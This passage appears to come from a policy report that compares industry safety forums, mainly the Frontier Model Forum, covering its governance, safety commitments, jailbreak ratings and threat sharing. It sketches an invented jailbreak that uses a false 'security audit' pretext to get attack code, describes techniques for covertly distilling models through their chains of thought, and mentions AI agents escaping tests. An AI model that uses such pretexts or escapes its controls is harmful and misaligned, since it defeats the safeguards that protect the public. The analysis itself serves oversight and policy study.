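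But the private centre had trouble growing. By December 2003 it had about 80 members, which the Treasury estimated held 40% of the sector's assets. The Treasury then bought $2 million of services so that the centre could serve all 30,000 financial institutions and cover physical threats too. In its *Announcement of the Next Generation Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (2003), the Treasury called this a one-time expense and said it expected membership fees to cover all the costs by the end of fiscal year 2005.

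Fees that rose with the level of service were central to the plan. In 2004 GAO listed five levels: free basic membership, then $750, $10,000, $25,000 and $50,000 a year. Small banks could get warnings without paying for analysis they had no staff to use, and large banks covered most of the cost. NIAC, a federal advisory council, urged other industries' centres to adopt tiers too, because it considered the costs of starting and running a centre "nearly insurmountable".

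FS-ISAC had also changed its legal form, partly to make public funding easier to obtain. Trade associations passed its urgent alerts to roughly a third of the more than 25,000 firms in the sector, far more than it had as members. These firms included those that held the vast majority of bank assets.

The arrangement lasted. ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, which reproduces FS-ISAC's tax filings, shows revenue of $4.1 million in 2011 and $50.9 million in 2024. Nearly 98% of the 2024 revenue came from services, and none came from donations or grants. FS-ISAC still lost money every year from 2018 to 2021. By 2025 it sorted member firms into nine tiers by industry and size. Firms in the lowest tier get one login to its alert system, and those in the highest get an unlimited number. Only firms in the top four tiers can join the monthly meetings of security chiefs.

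Members share sensitive reports because strict rules govern where the reports can go. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in the version effective from 2022, require every item to carry one of four colours:

| Colour | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients the source has chosen |
| Amber | Staff at a member firm who need it, and contractors bound to secrecy |
| Green | Members, peers and trusted government or infrastructure partners, but not the public |
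| White | Anyone |

Information without a colour label counts as amber, and firms must keep to the limits on sharing even after they leave the forum. Alerts do not name the firm that supplied the information unless that firm agrees. The rules also bar regulators and supervisors from members' channels, with a narrow exception for authorised staff who need the information, for example to protect their own systems.

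These rules make FS-ISAC a useful intermediary between banks and governments. Its two liaisons with the US government's cybersecurity agency and two with Britain's bring official warnings to the banks. FS-ISAC passes a firm's information to the agencies only if that firm explicitly consents. A bank can therefore warn the government about an attack without telling its supervisor that it was the victim.

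Officials came to rely on the connection. During the blackout of August 2003 and Hurricane Isabel a month later, the Department of Homeland Security contacted FS-ISAC to ask how the financial sector was coping, according to GAO. A federal notice republished by SAM Daily (2021) referred to the role of the sector's "primary communications channel" and announced that an agency intended to buy a membership without inviting competing bids. The Treasury had once paid to rebuild the centre. In April 2025 its cybersecurity office bought a Tier 2 membership for about $27,400, according to Federal Compass' *Treasury Awarded Contracts*.

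The rules also partly address free riding by rewarding firms that contribute. Members need a record of sharing to join a regional committee that sets the threat level, and news copied from the internet counts as a submission only if they can tie it to events at their own firm.

FS-ISAC had a daily service, paying members and a government that wanted a point of contact, but other centres had less. GAO found in 2004 that the food industry's centre had no funding, relied on volunteers and did no analysis because its members worried about privacy. The centre for emergency law enforcement had no staff after one part of the government transferred it to another. A forum can benefit from a government's need for a contact point, but one that depends entirely on the government can disappear in a reorganisation.

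### The Partnership on AI and the charge of reputation cover

The Partnership on AI tried to bring companies together with their critics, which was harder than passing on warnings. Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed it in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups (VentureBeat, *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020).

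Access Now, an international digital rights group, had joined about a year earlier. It hoped to help create ways to hold companies to account, and already saw ethical principles as only a first step towards binding rules. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

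The letter also said that members disagreed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions, a problem that had less to do with the companies' sincerity. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and a body that included companies selling such technology was unlikely to call for one. A group with more modest aims might have found membership worthwhile.

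The Partnership continued without it. In November 2020 it announced the AI Incident Database, a tool for recording and communicating harm from AI systems. The database suited a divided membership, because companies and campaigners can use such a record without agreeing on what the law should be. But the Partnership had no crisis like Christchurch to drive it, and no government needed it the way the Treasury needed FS-ISAC. It seems to have depended mostly on its members' willingness to keep taking part.

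One would also expect this if companies were using it to look responsible. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. On this view, a forum can last for years without changing anything because its members benefit from being seen there. Access Now's complaint in its letter that companies had not changed is consistent with this view, though Access Now did not go as far as Ochigame.

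The explanation fits FS-ISAC's early years poorly, because a bank could hardly have joined to impress the public when the centre kept its membership secret. Banks may have joined to stay on good terms with the Treasury, which by 2003 was urging every financial firm to do so. But membership cost thousands of dollars a year, so at least some banks probably read the warnings they were paying for.

Members' payments show that they value a service, but not that it makes anyone safer. FS-ISAC's rules mention measuring the success of its products by how people use them, but a bank's staff might read every alert without preventing any thefts. The Treasury's 2003 contract was more ambitious, with over 16 measures of the centre's effectiveness and of how much information the industry was sharing. The centre's employees also have good reasons to keep it going, including their pay. Its chief executive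 earned about $1.5 million in 2024.

GIFCT's founders had an obvious interest in looking active after the Christchurch attack, and they may well have made it an independent organisation partly for that reason. But its database can stop a video from spreading whatever their motives were, so evidence that a forum is good publicity does not rule out that it also improves safety.

Survival is also misleading because dissatisfied members leave. Access Now resigned from the Partnership because it thought the forum was failing, and the average opinion among the remaining members presumably rose. Asking only current members whether a forum works leaves out those who quit because they thought it didn't.

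Looking for specific decisions that a forum changed would be more informative. A bank can identify an alert that led it to block an attack, and a platform can count the videos it removed because another company had found them first. Tracing a company's decision to a set of shared principles is much harder, and Access Now had seen no such case after a year inside the Partnership.

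## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2024

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its four aims, set out in the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, were to advance safety research, identify good practice in building and releasing frontier models, share knowledge about risks with governments and academics, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change. The companies said they might support the Partnership on AI, but their own forum would have a much narrower membership. Only organisations that developed and deployed frontier models could join, which excluded campaign groups like Access Now.

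The four companies had promised something like this five days earlier. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) dates the White House's announcement of voluntary commitments to 21 July and lists seven signatories: the four founders, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The second of the eight commitments was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The companies also promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to reward people who report flaws.

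The founders did not mention this pledge when they launched the forum, but they had clearly read it. Their examples of society's greatest challenges were climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats, the same list that appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). So the forum was legally voluntary, but its founders set it up when the government was asking them to. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

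Some people were suspicious of the forum from the first day. Confino (2023) described it as possibly the first true AI lobby in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, and interviewed Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious about the forum but to use it anyway, since they would always know less about the models than the companies did. He thought lawmakers, not the forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

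### Who runs it and who pays

The forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Its first tax return, republished by the data site Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024. The forum had one class of voting members, and each member could appoint one director. The return lists five voting directors, apparently the four founders' appointees and the executive director, Chris Meserole. It labels four of them independent, but on a tax return this mostly means that the forum did not pay them or do business with them. These four worked for the companies that had appointed them and gave the forum about an hour a week.

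Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the job titles of the Forum's six company directors as of December 2025. Most work in policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Directors in these roles can pass on a warning but probably cannot stop their company from releasing a model. INPO, the nuclear industry's body, relies on chief executives instead.

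No outsider has a seat at the Frontier Model Forum. At the launch, the founders promised to set up an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds "over the coming months". More than a year later, in September 2024, the Forum was still promising one on its website, with members from academia and civil society. By September 2026, the same page no longer mentioned the board, and the annual report does not list one.

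Members' fees fund the forum's work and came to $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The forum does not publish what each company pays, but a flat fee of $500,000 would fit both totals, since four founders would pay $2 million and six members $3 million. At $3 million, the forum is about as big as GIFCT, the counter-terrorism forum, and has about 6% of the income of FS-ISAC, the banks' centre.

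The forum started slowly. Meserole arrived in October 2023, and the second employee was hired in March 2024. The forum spent just over $1 million in its first year, about a fifth of it on lawyers, and kept nearly as much in reserve. It reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy, and that no independent accountant had audited its books. These gaps are forgivable in an organisation with two employees, though they look odd in one that works on good practice.

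The Frontier Model Forum states on its website that it does not lobby. Its tax return is consistent with this, because the forum ticked the box for groups that spend no more than $2,000 on in-house lobbying. But it does try to influence what officials write. Its *Publications* page lists five formal comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, on subjects such as biological models and the national AI plan, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Fagan would count any attempt to influence policy as lobbying. The forum evidently uses a narrower definition, as American tax law does.

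### Getting in and getting thrown out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a safety record, which means publicly acknowledging that such models pose risks, publishing its guidelines for handling them, and having a review process that could delay or suspend a release. The third condition is that it take part in the forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

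The first condition is looser than it was at the launch, when the founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition would admit only a company that was about to take the lead. The forum later adopted its twelve-month definition to include more companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's public pages give no grounds or procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and they list no lesser penalty. They also do not include its bylaws, the number of votes a decision needs, or the names of any companies it has turned away. Asked on its tax form how it makes its governing documents available to the public, the forum answered that it had spent the year developing them, had added information about eligibility and governance to its website, and planned to do more.

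So outsiders cannot tell what would happen if a member stopped meeting the conditions, for example by abolishing its release reviews. The other members might have a contractual right to expel it, or they might only be able to hope that it would leave when its three years ran out. In the sharing game, fear of exclusion keeps a selfish member honest, but here even the members' rivals and regulators do not know whether exclusion is possible.

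Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum announced that, like the founders, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards. The membership page listed the same six companies in June 2025, and each had a director on the board that December. In late 2026 the forum released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes someone from every member except Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, since companies skip press releases for many reasons and Meta's three-year commitment should run until May 2027.

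Several large developers are missing from the forum's list of members. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord of 2026, and two of them, Nvidia and SpaceX (which develops the Grok models), are not on the list. No Chinese company is on it either. These absences limit the forum's warnings about flaws more than its work on testing methods, because a good method is useful even if half the industry ignores it, while a warning doesn't help a developer that never receives it.

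### Paying outsiders to build tests

In late 2023 the founders also set up the AI Safety Fund, with several charitable foundations and the donor Jaan Tallinn, to pay for research by people outside their companies. The fund had $12 million, several times the forum's own annual budget. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological dangers, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

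One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. A model that does well on it could give someone whose experiment keeps failing the sort of help that a textbook doesn't. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts covering the steps towards a bacterial weapon. The company withheld its dataset pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

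The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. The second round of grants was the first awarded by the companies' own association. Nothing suggests that it chose badly, and a test like SecureBio's is useful whoever pays for it. But the forum now helps decide which tests of its members' models get built. A researcher who wants another grant has some reason to avoid a project that would embarrass all six companies, and she no longer has an intermediary to reassure her.

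### Agreeing on methods and running tests

Most of what the forum has produced is guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The reports mainly explain how to carry out a safety framework, which is a company's written policy for handling the worst risks from its models. They follow the order in which a company would need them:

- how to assess what a model can do
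- which risks to cover, and where to set the thresholds that trigger extra precautions
- which safeguards to apply
- how to use outside assessors

The fifth, from February 2026, applies all this to advanced cyberattacks.

Some of the briefs address questions that companies can hardly settle alone. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biological tests into three tiers, for the public, for trusted experts, and for the company only. If each developer set its own tiers, the most open one could publish something dangerous, and the most secretive could cite biosecurity to withhold nearly everything. Another brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

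The forum's publications page lists no test results for named models. The forum helps members agree on how to test, but each member decides whether to test its own models. A phrase like "industry testing standards" can obscure this difference. Six companies could endorse the same method but apply it with different amounts of effort, or to different versions of a model, and readers couldn't tell from the method itself.

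The jailbreak scheme gives companies a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores each one on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the technique is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, one company might treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another treats it as a minor bug. The forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December 2026. But the announcement does not commit any member to rating its own jailbreaks or publishing the scores.

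Agreeing on methods requires little of the companies, which is probably why the forum started with it. Members did not sign an agreement to share information about actual threats and vulnerabilities until March 2025.

### Promises at Seoul, and two sets of scores

The day after Amazon and Meta joined the forum, governments meeting in Seoul announced a second set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All six forum members were among the 16 signatories (Benjamin, *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*). Each company promised to publish a safety framework. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control or mitigate (Data Center Knowledge, *Microsoft, Amazon, IBM Pledge to Publish AI Safety Measures for Models*, 2024).

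Researchers have since checked both sets of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by the time of the study. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each scored every company independently, agreed on roughly three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

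The average was 53%. The six forum members took the top six places:

| Company | Share of the 30 questions satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of the ten companies outside the forum | 40.7% |

Most of this gap of 34 points probably has causes other than the forum. The forum admits only companies that publish their safety guidelines, and the study scored companies on what they publish. Members also develop the most advanced models, whereas some of the other signatories mainly build products on top of models or supply the companies that make them, and several of the commitments fit those signatories badly. Membership directly earned companies about 3 points. One of the study's 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and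 colleagues answered it largely by checking who was in the Frontier Model Forum.

A comparison over time would be more informative, but the study has only one score each for Amazon and Meta. Both companies signed the commitments ten months before they joined the forum, so scoring them at both dates might show whether anything changed when they joined.

All 16 companies met the criterion for joining an information-sharing forum or mechanism, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, though some may have good protections that they prefer not to describe. The White House had set up no way to find out, which Wang and colleagues consider the main flaw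 in the commitments.

The record on the Seoul promises is worse. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found 12 published frameworks, so at least four of the 16 signatories had not published one. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

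These numbers do not show that companies kept their White House promises and broke their Seoul ones, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for fairly modest steps, while Stelling and colleagues held a young industry to the standards of older ones. A company can also do more or less than its framework commits it to. The complaints about wording are harder to dismiss. Companies used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so companies could all loosen their safeguards together without any of them breaking its own rules.

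In the study, a company that adopted the best practice from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Spreading good practice among developers is the first of the forum's mandates, but by late 2025, after two years of its work, even its best-scoring member was well below 54%.

### Trust first, sanctions later

The case against the forum is that it shares the most important flaws of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Employees of the member companies fill the board, and no outsider has a vote. Membership requires a published safety policy and a review process, neither of which guarantees a safe result. No published rule allows members to act against one that breaks its promises. Membership also lets the companies tell lawmakers that they belong to a safety organisation.

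The argument for starting with lenient rules is that competitors have to trust one another before they will accept stricter ones. At the launch, the founders spoke of "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information, and it took them 20 months to agree on one. A forum that had opened with fines and outside inspectors might have had no members. There are so few frontier developers that losing even one would have weakened the forum, and a company that expects to be punished for admitting a flaw has a reason to keep quiet about it. FS-ISAC also began in secrecy, and banks came to rely on it.

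This is a reasonable defence of having no sanctions, at least for the first few years, but it explains the absence of outsiders much less well. An advisory board of academics and campaigners could have criticised the forum's priorities without seeing company secrets, and the founders evidently thought so when they promised one. Publishing the bylaws would not have exposed any secrets either, and a company deciding whether to share information with five rivals would presumably want to know what happens to a member that breaks confidentiality.

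## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, 2025 to 2026

The members of the Frontier Model Forum practised sharing material that was already public before they agreed to share confidential information. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI had published reports on how people misused its models. The forum made sure that researchers doing similar work at the other companies heard about both. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what rivals could safely tell one another in private. The forum announced the resulting agreement, which all the members had signed, on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

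### What the agreement covers

Members may share information that falls into any of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report might describe the attackers, their methods or the technical traces they leave.
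- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon or acting without human control. A developer whose AI agents escaped a test, as happened at several companies in 2026, could share what it learned under this heading.

The forum describes the scope as narrow. It covers major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

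In the agreement's first year, only the six members could send or receive reports, and they did not have to send any. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) calls the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". A company that finds a serious flaw in its own model can tell nobody and remain a member in good standing, at least under the forum's public rules.

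The agreement is stricter about how companies use the reports they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting attacks, building safety tests and training a model to close a known gap, and limits them to safety and security. A company that learns of a rival's jailbreak may use it to strengthen its own model, but not to win over the rival's customers. This would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how a competitor's safeguard failed can't forget it when she returns to designing products.

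The forum is vaguer about how it protects the source of a report. It describes a secure, confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with competition law. But its public pages do not include the text of the agreement or any information on whether reports name the sender or what happens to a member that leaks one. FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre, publishes its rules on both secrecy and anonymity. Anonymity would protect members less in the forum, because in a group of six the other five could often guess whose model had failed.

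### One report, from discovery to repair

The forum has not published its step-by-step procedure, so this example is invented, but it follows the rules described above. An engineer at company A notices that the company's model will write working attack code if the user says the request is part of a security audit. She repeats the request many times, finds that it works about half the time, and tells her security team, which starts working on a fix.

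Company A must decide whether to tell the others. Its lawyers check that the flaw fits one of the three categories and that the report doesn't mention prices, customers or launch plans, which rivals can get into legal trouble for discussing. The security team would rather wait until the fix is ready, because until then five competitors would know of a working attack on its model. But if every company needs ten days to fix the flaw, waiting leaves the competitors exposed until day 20, while sharing at once lets every company fix it by day 10.

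Before sending the report, the team removes the attack code the model produced and any description of how the company's filters work. It keeps the trick, a few sample prompts and the success rate. The team could easily remove too much and leave only a warning that "false pretexts can defeat safeguards", which is safe to send but which every recipient already knows.

The team might also attach a severity score, using the forum's draft rating scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales, the most important of which is how much capability the attacker gains. A jailbreak gets a 3 on that scale if the model then performs about as well as it would with no safeguards, and a 0 if the attacker could get equally good help elsewhere. The score can therefore fall as other tools catch up,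 even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. The forum advises against relying on the draft until it is final.

The report reaches people at the other five companies who work on safeguards against cyberattacks. Company B tries the prompts, finds that they work on its model too, and trains the model to refuse them. Company C's model already refuses them. Company D plans to look into it but has a launch that week.

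The public sees none of this. A user might notice that B's model has become more restrictive about security audits. Months later the forum might announce that members have been exchanging jailbreaks, but nobody outside could tell that B acted on this jailbreak and D did not.

### What outsiders can verify

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, dated 16 February 2026, was the Frontier Model Forum's first account of its results. It reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It did not include the number of reports, an example of a flaw that somebody fixed, or how many of the six companies had contributed.

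The most specific result was guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which members had developed through the channel as a by-product. These prompts are requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells might come from a student or from someone planning to spread one. If companies answer such questions differently, an attacker has a reason to try several of them. The forum hoped to publish more about these resources later in the year.

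In May the Frontier Model Forum claimed that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not name any. Its *Annual Report* (2025) also describes the three categories without figures. The forum's page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only three updates: the announcement, the February report and the May brief.

Outsiders can verify that the forum announced an agreement and which companies and subjects it covers. They have to rely on the forum, which the companies fund, for the claims that the companies use the agreement and that models are safer as a result. Those claims may well be true, but the forum could easily publish better evidence without helping attackers or embarrassing a member. It could give the number of reports in each category, how many members sent at least one, how long recipients took to respond,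 and how many reports led to a changed safeguard. The US Treasury asked the banks' centre for similar measures in 2003.

A large number of reports would not show that the sharing works, since six companies could exchange hundreds of trivial jailbreaks. Independent researchers could test it more directly by running a private collection of jailbreaks every week on models from members and non-members. If one member fixed a vulnerability and the other members then fixed it sooner than non-members did, that would suggest that warnings were reaching them. The comparison would be rough, because members also have bigger security teams and might fix vulnerabilities faster anyway. The researchers would also have to keep their jailbreaks secret long enough to see the pattern.

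### Why the forum separates sharing from reporting

The forum is secretive partly because it thinks a channel for learning should not also be a channel for enforcement. Its brief of 12 May 2026 distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, though people often treat the three as the same. To see the difference, suppose a criminal finds the invented jailbreak before company B has fixed its model, and uses B's model to break into a hospital.

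| | Who communicates with whom | When | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | A warns B and the other members about the jailbreak | Before any attack, and continuously | So that everyone can prevent one |
| Incident reporting | B notifies the responsible authority | After the attack, within a set period | So that the authority knows what happened |
| Incident response | B's security team works with the hospital and outside experts | During the attack and the recovery | To stop the damage and repair it |

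The Frontier Model Forum argues that merging voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting does harm in several ways, most importantly because companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. In the six-member sharing game from the first section, sharing was worthwhile at d ≥ 2/15, where 2 was the burden of making a report and 15 the value of the other members' reports. If each report also brought an expected legal burden of 8, sharing would be worthwhile only at d ≥ (2 + 8)/15, or 2/3. Sharing among six firms would then be about as hard to sustain as sharing between two.

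Merging also makes reporting worse. If the rules require a report for every near miss, an authority may receive so many that it overlooks the serious ones. If a report is due before a company knows the cause, the company has to guess. The forum also thinks lawmakers are likely to assume, wrongly, that a government office that receives reports will have people who can act on them.

Although the forum's members benefit from an argument for keeping their warnings away from regulators, the argument about near misses is probably right. FS-ISAC bars supervisors from its channels for the same reason, and banks do use it. But a company could treat the private channel as a substitute for official reporting, telling five rivals about an accident without telling the authorities. The forum can't prevent this, and its slides for a 14 May workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, describe it as "not involved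 in mandatory incident reporting". Keeping private sharing separate from mandatory reporting therefore protects the public only if someone else runs a reporting system that works.

### A channel to governments

By 2026 the forum was trying harder to pass information to governments, as its founders had intended. In February it planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers first, and to build secure channels to governments "as needed". In May it was still working on both. It was also appearing before officials more often, first at the NIST workshop and then in Congress.

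In testimony on 4 June 2026, Meserole argued that policymakers are repeatedly surprised by developments that experts expect. He counted three such surprises in about three years, which *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists as the arrival of GPT, the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough, and then Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. His written evidence included a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos.

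A single forecast picked out afterwards is weak evidence that no informed person was surprised. But if Meserole is right, that doesn't reflect especially well on the forum, which had been responsible for telling governments about AI risks since 2023.

It is also unclear how much the US government needs the forum as a go-between. Meserole acknowledged that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI. The forum's distinctive asset is the information its members share with one another. An official with six separate channels might hear about six incidents that seem unrelated, while someone who had seen all the members' reports might recognise that one attacker was behind them. But members presumably speak freely in the forum partly because officials are not listening, so they will become more guarded as the forum becomes more useful to the government.

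Meserole asked for clearer rules on what companies can share under competition and export-control law, and on whether agencies might have to publish what companies tell them voluntarily. The banks had the same worry about publication in 1999. He also advised building on existing channels instead of creating new institutions, because trust takes time. The advice is sensible, and following it would also protect the forum's own role.

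Another witness at the hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them for surveillance. His example was EternalBlue, a flaw that the National Security Agency discovered and hostile actors later exploited. An agency that received a jailbreak through the forum might have a similar motive to keep it working. The forum would therefore need to know which part of the government would see a report, and whether that part's job was to fix flaws or to use them.

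### Signs that someone is copying a model

In spring 2026 the channel gained a use with more obvious commercial value, concerning distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The forum calls it adversarial distillation when someone copies a model's abilities covertly, often by breaking the terms of use.

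The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief dated 23 February, describes the main techniques for copying a model. The most valuable target is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. Companies usually hide most of this, so a copier might ask the model to show its working on hard science problems, to correct someone else's reasoning, or to mark answers and explain the marks. In another method, the copier gives the same prompts to the original model (the teacher) and the copy (the student), and trains a third model to tell their answers apart. The copier then trains the student until the third model can no longer distinguish its answers from the teacher's.

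Copying a model is hard to detect because honest users make the same requests. Just Security reports that three American developers disclosed large-scale copying attempts in February. Anthropic revealed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily have. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models.

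Companies can detect more copying of their models if they pool their account records. Suppose that three developers each investigate any group of 50 or more accounts that share a payment method, and that a copier uses one payment method to open 30 accounts with each developer. None of them would investigate based on its own records, but together they would find 90 linked accounts.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the forum to detect copying that broke their terms of service (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but Meserole confirmed part of it under oath two months later. He told the subcommittee that competition law had made the forum cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that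 members had not discussed how to counter it. Members have therefore talked about detection, but neither source establishes whether they exchange lists of suspicious accounts or whether any of this has stopped a copier.

### Safety work or commercial protection

The safety argument is that copying transfers a model's skills but not its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants a model that programs well asks the original model thousands of programming questions and few that it would refuse. The copy learns to write code, including code that could be used in an attack, but sees hardly any examples of refusal. Meserole said that a foreign government could use the copied abilities against American infrastructure, and that if the copier releases its model openly, criminals of all kinds can use it without safeguards.

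Some people who copy models also break into computers. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, testified that in January Google took down IPIDEA, a network that made its users' traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. More than 500 threat actors had been using it to copy models and to hide their locations. Information that identifies someone copying models might therefore also help identify a hacker.

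The commercial argument starts with how companies decide which copying is wrong. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that people in the field largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor. The forum's brief defines authorised distillation by whether the copier has permission, and Bloomberg's report refers to breaches of the terms of service. Neither criterion depends on whether the resulting model is safe. A rival that copied Claude without permission would be in the wrong even if it added excellent safeguards, while a reckless copy would be acceptable if the company making it had permission.

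The abilities that copiers want don't show whether distillation is a safety problem or a commercial one. The forum's list includes scientific reasoning, writing and running code, understanding images, and general problem-solving, all of which could help an attacker but are also what customers pay for. At the hearing, Meserole said the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about four to six months, and he suspected that distillation was partly responsible. Some of the gap may have closed because foreign developers improved their own methods. A smaller lead also hurts American companies commercially, even if every model on the market is safe.

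Defenders can reply that permission is a reasonable stand-in for safety, because a developer can't inspect the safeguards of a model that someone is secretly building. They can also point out that a company may block a copier's account to protect both the public and its own sales. This seems right, so the agreement's rule that members may act on shared information only for safety and security is not much help here.

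The companies' behaviour in other cases would reveal more about whether safety comes first. If it does, members should want to warn developers outside the forum, including competitors, when the same copiers are targeting them. They should also care about dangerous open models that involve no copying, since Meserole's point about criminals applies equally to those. The forum's plan to share information with other frontier developers would be a good start on warning those outside it.

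*AI Distillation Attacks*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that companies' own defences against copying are necessary but insufficient, and that the government has to act as well. It notes that large-scale copying takes a lot of computing power, so restricting exports of advanced chips would also limit it. If that is right, the forum's detection work would be only one part of the defence.

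The copying problem may still help to keep the forum going, because it gives members a selfish reason to maintain a channel that they can also use for other warnings. But members may be tempted to report Chinese copiers more readily than holes in their own safeguards, which are embarrassing to disclose. Frequent reports of copying could then hide a shortage of reports about members' own flaws. Publishing the number of reports by category would help to show whether this is happening, because signs of copying would presumably count as threats and a company's own flaws as vulnerabilities.

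## Developers testing each other's models, 2025 to 2026

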